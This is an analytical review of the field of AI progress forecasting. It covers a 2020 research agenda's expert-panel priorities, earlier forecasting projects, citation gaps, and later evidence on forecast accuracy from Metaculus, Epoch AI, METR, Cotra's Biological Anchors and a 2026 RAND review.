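Participants could skip any item, and scoring them all took 134 scores, so most means are based on five to nine answers. If one of the eight people who rated validation had scored it a point lower, its mean would have fallen by 0.125, putting it below informing decision makers. It is unclear how many people rated hybrid methods, because the results table lists six but the text mentions five in one place and two in another.

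Some of the larger gaps probably reflect what the panel thought. Hybrid methods scored 1.53 points higher than forecasting tournaments, nearly three times the difference that chance would typically produce with so few raters. Their lead over extrapolation was only 0.45, about what chance would typically produce. Statistical methods also did better as a group than judgmental ones. Five of the nine methods rated most important were statistical, and one was judgmental.

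The scores also depended on wording. The question about a new discipline for measuring AI tied for the lowest importance score of any question, while metrics that allow comparison with people ranked third among the methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the two items described much the same work.

It is odd that tournaments came third from last among the methods when validation came first among the questions. Tournament participants forecast events that will resolve fairly soon, which is one of the quickest ways to get forecasts that anyone can validate. Perhaps the panel judged tournaments only as a source of predictions about AI, or doubted that skill at predicting next year's events carries over to distant ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues questioned the low scores for judgment, noting that Philip Tetlock, whose books criticise expert judgment and scenario analysis, had come to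 think both useful for forecasting AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the scores and their own experience to suggest specific projects. In one, researchers would try to predict the best score on a language benchmark at a set date using only the sizes of the largest model and the largest dataset. In another, doctoral students in AI would answer the same questions as users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, so that researchers could compare the methods once the questions resolved. They suggested students because experts were few and might tire of surveys and stop answering them.

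They gave the highest priority to literature reviews, which newcomers could write with few resources. They called these reviews the most feasible method, although the panel had rated expert adjustment, in which experts correct a model's output, slightly higher (4.60 against 4.43).

### Partial maps before 2020

Several earlier projects had done parts of this work. AI Impacts, which began in 2014, collected and summarised other people's predictions. Its *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) lists ten surveys, the collection of public statements that MIRI had commissioned, and several longer written analyses, with notes on their likely biases. The guide covered most of the existing forecasts of human-level AI but did not set out which research should come next.

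Miles Brundage had proposed in a 2016 workshop paper that researchers model AI progress from several inputs at once instead of extending a single trend. In 2017 the AI Index, a project based at Stanford, began publishing yearly figures on research papers, investment and technical performance. Its organisers collected the kind of data forecasters need but did not set out a programme of forecasting research.

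The closest precursor was Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, which included mapping the technology's possible paths as one part of a larger programme. Dafoe also said that a good forecasting target should be objectively checkable, reasonably likely to happen soon, and informative about something decision makers care about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues adopted these criteria and asked other researchers to extend them.

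In the meantime, two platforms had been collecting their users' forecasts about AI and many other subjects. SciCast, a science and technology prediction market based at George Mason University, ran until 2015, and Metaculus opened that year. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues were still recommending studying which of the platforms' AI questions had been useful and how they had resolved.

### Who cited whom

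*Forecasting AI Progress* lists 105 references. They include Michie's 1972 poll, Russell and Norvig's textbook, Armstrong and Sotala's study of predictions, and the surveys by Baum, by Müller and Bostrom, and by Grace. They also include work by Frey and Osborne and OpenAI's work on training compute. Six of the references are to a single forecasting handbook and its chapters.

The agenda's reference list leaves out Turing, Simon and Newell, Moravec and Kurzweil. It also omits Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, though it includes a later paper by Helmer on the Delphi technique. Only three of the works on AI date from before 2000, and about three in five of all the entries date from 2016 or later. The agenda draws its early history mostly from Muehlhauser's review, and not always accurately. It dates the Dartmouth conference to 1958 instead of 1956. It also describes a poll of the conference's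 participants, which is probably a confusion with the vote at the fiftieth anniversary.

Similarly, earlier authors who ran surveys knew one another's work but had less contact with the economists. Müller and Bostrom, for example, reprinted Michie's results. Frey and Osborne cited Armstrong and Sotala to warn that technological progress is hard to predict, but did not use their methods.

These links did not become much stronger after 2020. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter to improving forecasting infrastructure, and several of their proposals resemble ones in the 2020 agenda. But the reference lists for that chapter and for those on methods, the causes of disagreement and strategy do not include the agenda. They do not include Frey and Osborne either, although two of these chapters deal with how AI spreads through the economy.

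Corrections have also failed to reach later papers. Sarma and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, without mentioning the error Katja Grace found in that comparison in 2016. Grace published her correction online, while the original paper remained in print and others continued to cite it.

### Why it took until 2020

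None of these sources directly explains why nobody had written an agenda before. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe obstacles to forecasting AI, and some of these might also have delayed a research agenda, but that is an inference. One way to test a proposed cause is to check whether it had changed by 2020, since an obstacle that was just as large then as in 1990 cannot have been what prevented an agenda.

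The lack of a common target fails this test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues blame it for part of the difficulty. They suggest that the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* may have published so few broad studies of AI because AI has many branches, each of which could transform the economy separately. (Two of the main studies, by Baum and colleagues and by Frey and Osborne, did appear there.) But Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote their agenda without a common target, and the panel's answers included several questions about how to choose one. Disagreement over targets made forecasts hard to compare, which is a reason to want an agenda.

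Resolved forecasts were still scarce in 2020. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they had to judge forecasting methods by their record in related fields because few people had made proper forecasts about AI. Forecasters were partly responsible for the shortage, since more forecasts would have resolved by 2020 if more forecasters had chosen near-term events. Gordon and Helmer's panel, for example, had predicted that dozens of developments would happen by 1980, and anyone could have scored those forecasts then.

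Embarrassment over the failure of the first forecasts explains the 1970s and 1980s, when few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, better than it explains the lack of a research agenda before 2020. AI Impacts accepts that a handful of very early forecasts were too optimistic but disputes that old forecasts generally were, and Sarma and colleagues also think that people exaggerate the early hype. An exaggerated story could still have deterred researchers. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys since 2006, so any embarrassment had stopped preventing forecasts well over a decade before the agenda appeared.

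More performance data became available at about the right time to explain why the agenda came in 2020. Outside games, few abilities had long series of results before the 2010s, and the first broad collections came in 2017. But some of the data could have been gathered earlier. When OpenAI extended its record of training compute back to 1959, it used details that researchers had published decades before. A panel can also decide that collecting performance data is important without already having any.

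Scattered publication made it harder to see what already existed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention in a footnote that people shared significant work on mapping AI's future only through private documents, on services such as Google Docs. AI Impacts published on its own website, and other discussions took place on forums. The fate of Grace's correction is evidence that this matters. But the literature is still scattered, and Sarma and colleagues found most of their sources on blogs, forums and prediction platforms. Scattered publication may therefore have slowed a research agenda, but it did not make one impossible.

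Funding for AI forecasting came late. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, but its questions were about geopolitics. In 2017 Tetlock asked IARPA to pay for a new kind of tournament, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues later recommended for AI, but the agency did not fund it. Open Philanthropy commissioned a large set of AI forecasts in 2019. But emailing a questionnaire to 32 people costs little, so a lack of money can't have prevented this particular study. Its more likely effect was to keep the number of forecasters small.

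The best explanation is probably that too few people had been available to write an agenda or to use one. Even in 2020 the organisers could find only 32 experts, and as far as they knew, six of those who did not take part were no longer working on AI forecasting. The organisers most wanted to help researchers in AI safety and governance, fields that had grown quickly only in the previous few years. Those researchers were also used to writing agendas. The reference list includes Dafoe's and three for technical safety work, all from 2016 to 2018. This explanation fits the timing better than the others, though no author in the field has confirmed it.

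### Checking the forecasts

Researchers have since worked on many of the panel's priorities, but not necessarily because of the agenda. Some of the projects began before it appeared, and the people who ran them rarely mention it.

The most progress has been on validation, the panel's top question. In 2023 Metaculus analysed all of its resolved questions about AI, of which 64 had yes-or-no answers and 88 asked for a number or date. On the yes-or-no questions, its users' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

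An earlier critic had looked at a smaller set of the questions and called the platform's performance close to chance. Metaculus replied that even perfect calibration does not guarantee a low score, since a forecaster who rightly gives an event a 60% chance can expect to score 0.24. In a simulation that treated the users' forecasts as perfectly calibrated, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The reply is fair but limited, since always forecasting 50% is an easy baseline to beat and Metaculus was assessing its own product.

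For the other 88 questions, Metaculus averaged the Brier score over every possible threshold, scoring the forecast chance that a number would be below 10, below 11 and so on. The users scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range. The weighted version scored 0.103 on these questions, slightly worse than the plain median.

The forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 did less well. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. On average, forecasters gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability that an even spread would have given it, compared with about 4.5 times across all such questions on Metaculus. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year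 before they resolved, which was unusual for the site and made them harder.

Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because two errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The first error is more informative, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that, as far as Prieto could tell, mostly ran numerical simulations rather than AI. A temporary jump in the price of graphics chips also caused the largest misses on computing. Forecasts that looked further ahead were no less accurate, but the comparison only covered horizons of about two years or less.

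Other researchers have also found that forecasters underestimate benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The experts did better in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

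A more recent example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one. The forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but five problems are a weak basis for saying that progress was five years ahead of expectations.

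These results amount to fewer independent tests than there are studies. Most of the benchmarks measured language, mathematics or programming in the years when language models were improving fastest, so a forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would have been wrong about nearly all of them. The errors are little evidence about forecasts for robots, where respondents to the 2016 survey had expected too much progress.

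Tournaments and standing panels have produced much of this evidence, even though tournaments received a low score in 2020. They have also let researchers compare types of forecaster, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues had wanted. The Forecasting Research Institute now plans to identify its most accurate panel members and find out what they believe about other questions.

### Metrics, models and decision makers

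Epoch AI has taken up much of the work on indicators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had proposed a shared database of every indicator that might help forecasters, and Epoch AI now maintains a public database of training compute, hardware efficiency, power use and costs. In 2023 it also published a literature review of earlier forecasts of transformative AI, a type of review the agenda had given the highest priority.

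METR's time horizon is the clearest example of a metric that compares AI systems with people. It summarizes a system's results on many tasks as one number, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Forecasters can plot this number over time and extrapolate it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months from 2019, and METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Forecasters still have to decide how success at such tasks relates to success at a whole job.

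The panel also rated it important to assess how much a benchmark shows about real progress (4.20), which has become harder. Developers can train a system to do well on a particular test, and test questions can end up in its training data. Who pays for a test matters too. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

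The panel's favourite method, combining data with judgment, has produced some of the most influential forecasts since 2020. In July of that year, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or natural selection performed over the whole of evolution. She then projected when developers would be able to afford that much. The cost projection draws on data, but choosing among the biological comparisons, which differ by many orders of magnitude, is a matter of judgment.

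Cotra's median date was about 2050 in the original report and about 2040 two years later, after algorithms had improved faster than she expected. Sarma and colleagues write that other researchers have criticised her main assumptions, but that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results of such models or check them for coding errors. The field has therefore adopted the panel's preferred method without the validation that the panel thought most important.

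There is less sign of progress on informing decision makers. The Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to supply precise predictions relevant to policy, but Sarma and colleagues, who wrote mainly for officials in the United States, report that decision makers have seldom made much use of forecasts. One reason is that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still can't tell whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which would give the chance of the event with and without the policy.

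### RAND's judgment in 2026

Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting infrastructure is still immature. They say it lacks resolved forecasts to measure accuracy against, benchmarks that do not quickly become too easy or open to manipulation, continuous information about what AI systems can do, and independent checks of influential models. They compare the field with the early years of climate projection, when a few groups made important forecasts with little feedback.

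Language models from three companies wrote most of that report's text. The human authors supplied the outlines and revised the drafts, where they found citations to nonexistent papers and overconfident claims. Each of them then checked every reference. This should have caught invented sources, but checking that a paper exists and says what the text reports doesn't show whether someone has since corrected it, as happened with Armstrong and Sotala's paper.

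Other evidence supports most of the judgment, so it does not depend on trusting the drafts. The complaint about resolved forecasts needs qualifying, because although nobody can yet score a forecast of artificial general intelligence, Metaculus alone had more than 150 resolved questions about AI by 2023. Researchers in 2020 had far fewer to work with. We do not yet know whether people who do well on those questions also do well on questions about the 2040s.

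Sarma and colleagues want new forecasting tournaments on events six to 24 months away, with records of each forecaster's accuracy, and independent teams to rebuild the main models and test their assumptions. They admit that if the forecasts with the shortest timelines are right, most of this work would arrive too late to be useful. They recommend it anyway, because building infrastructure that proves unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than lacking it when it is needed.
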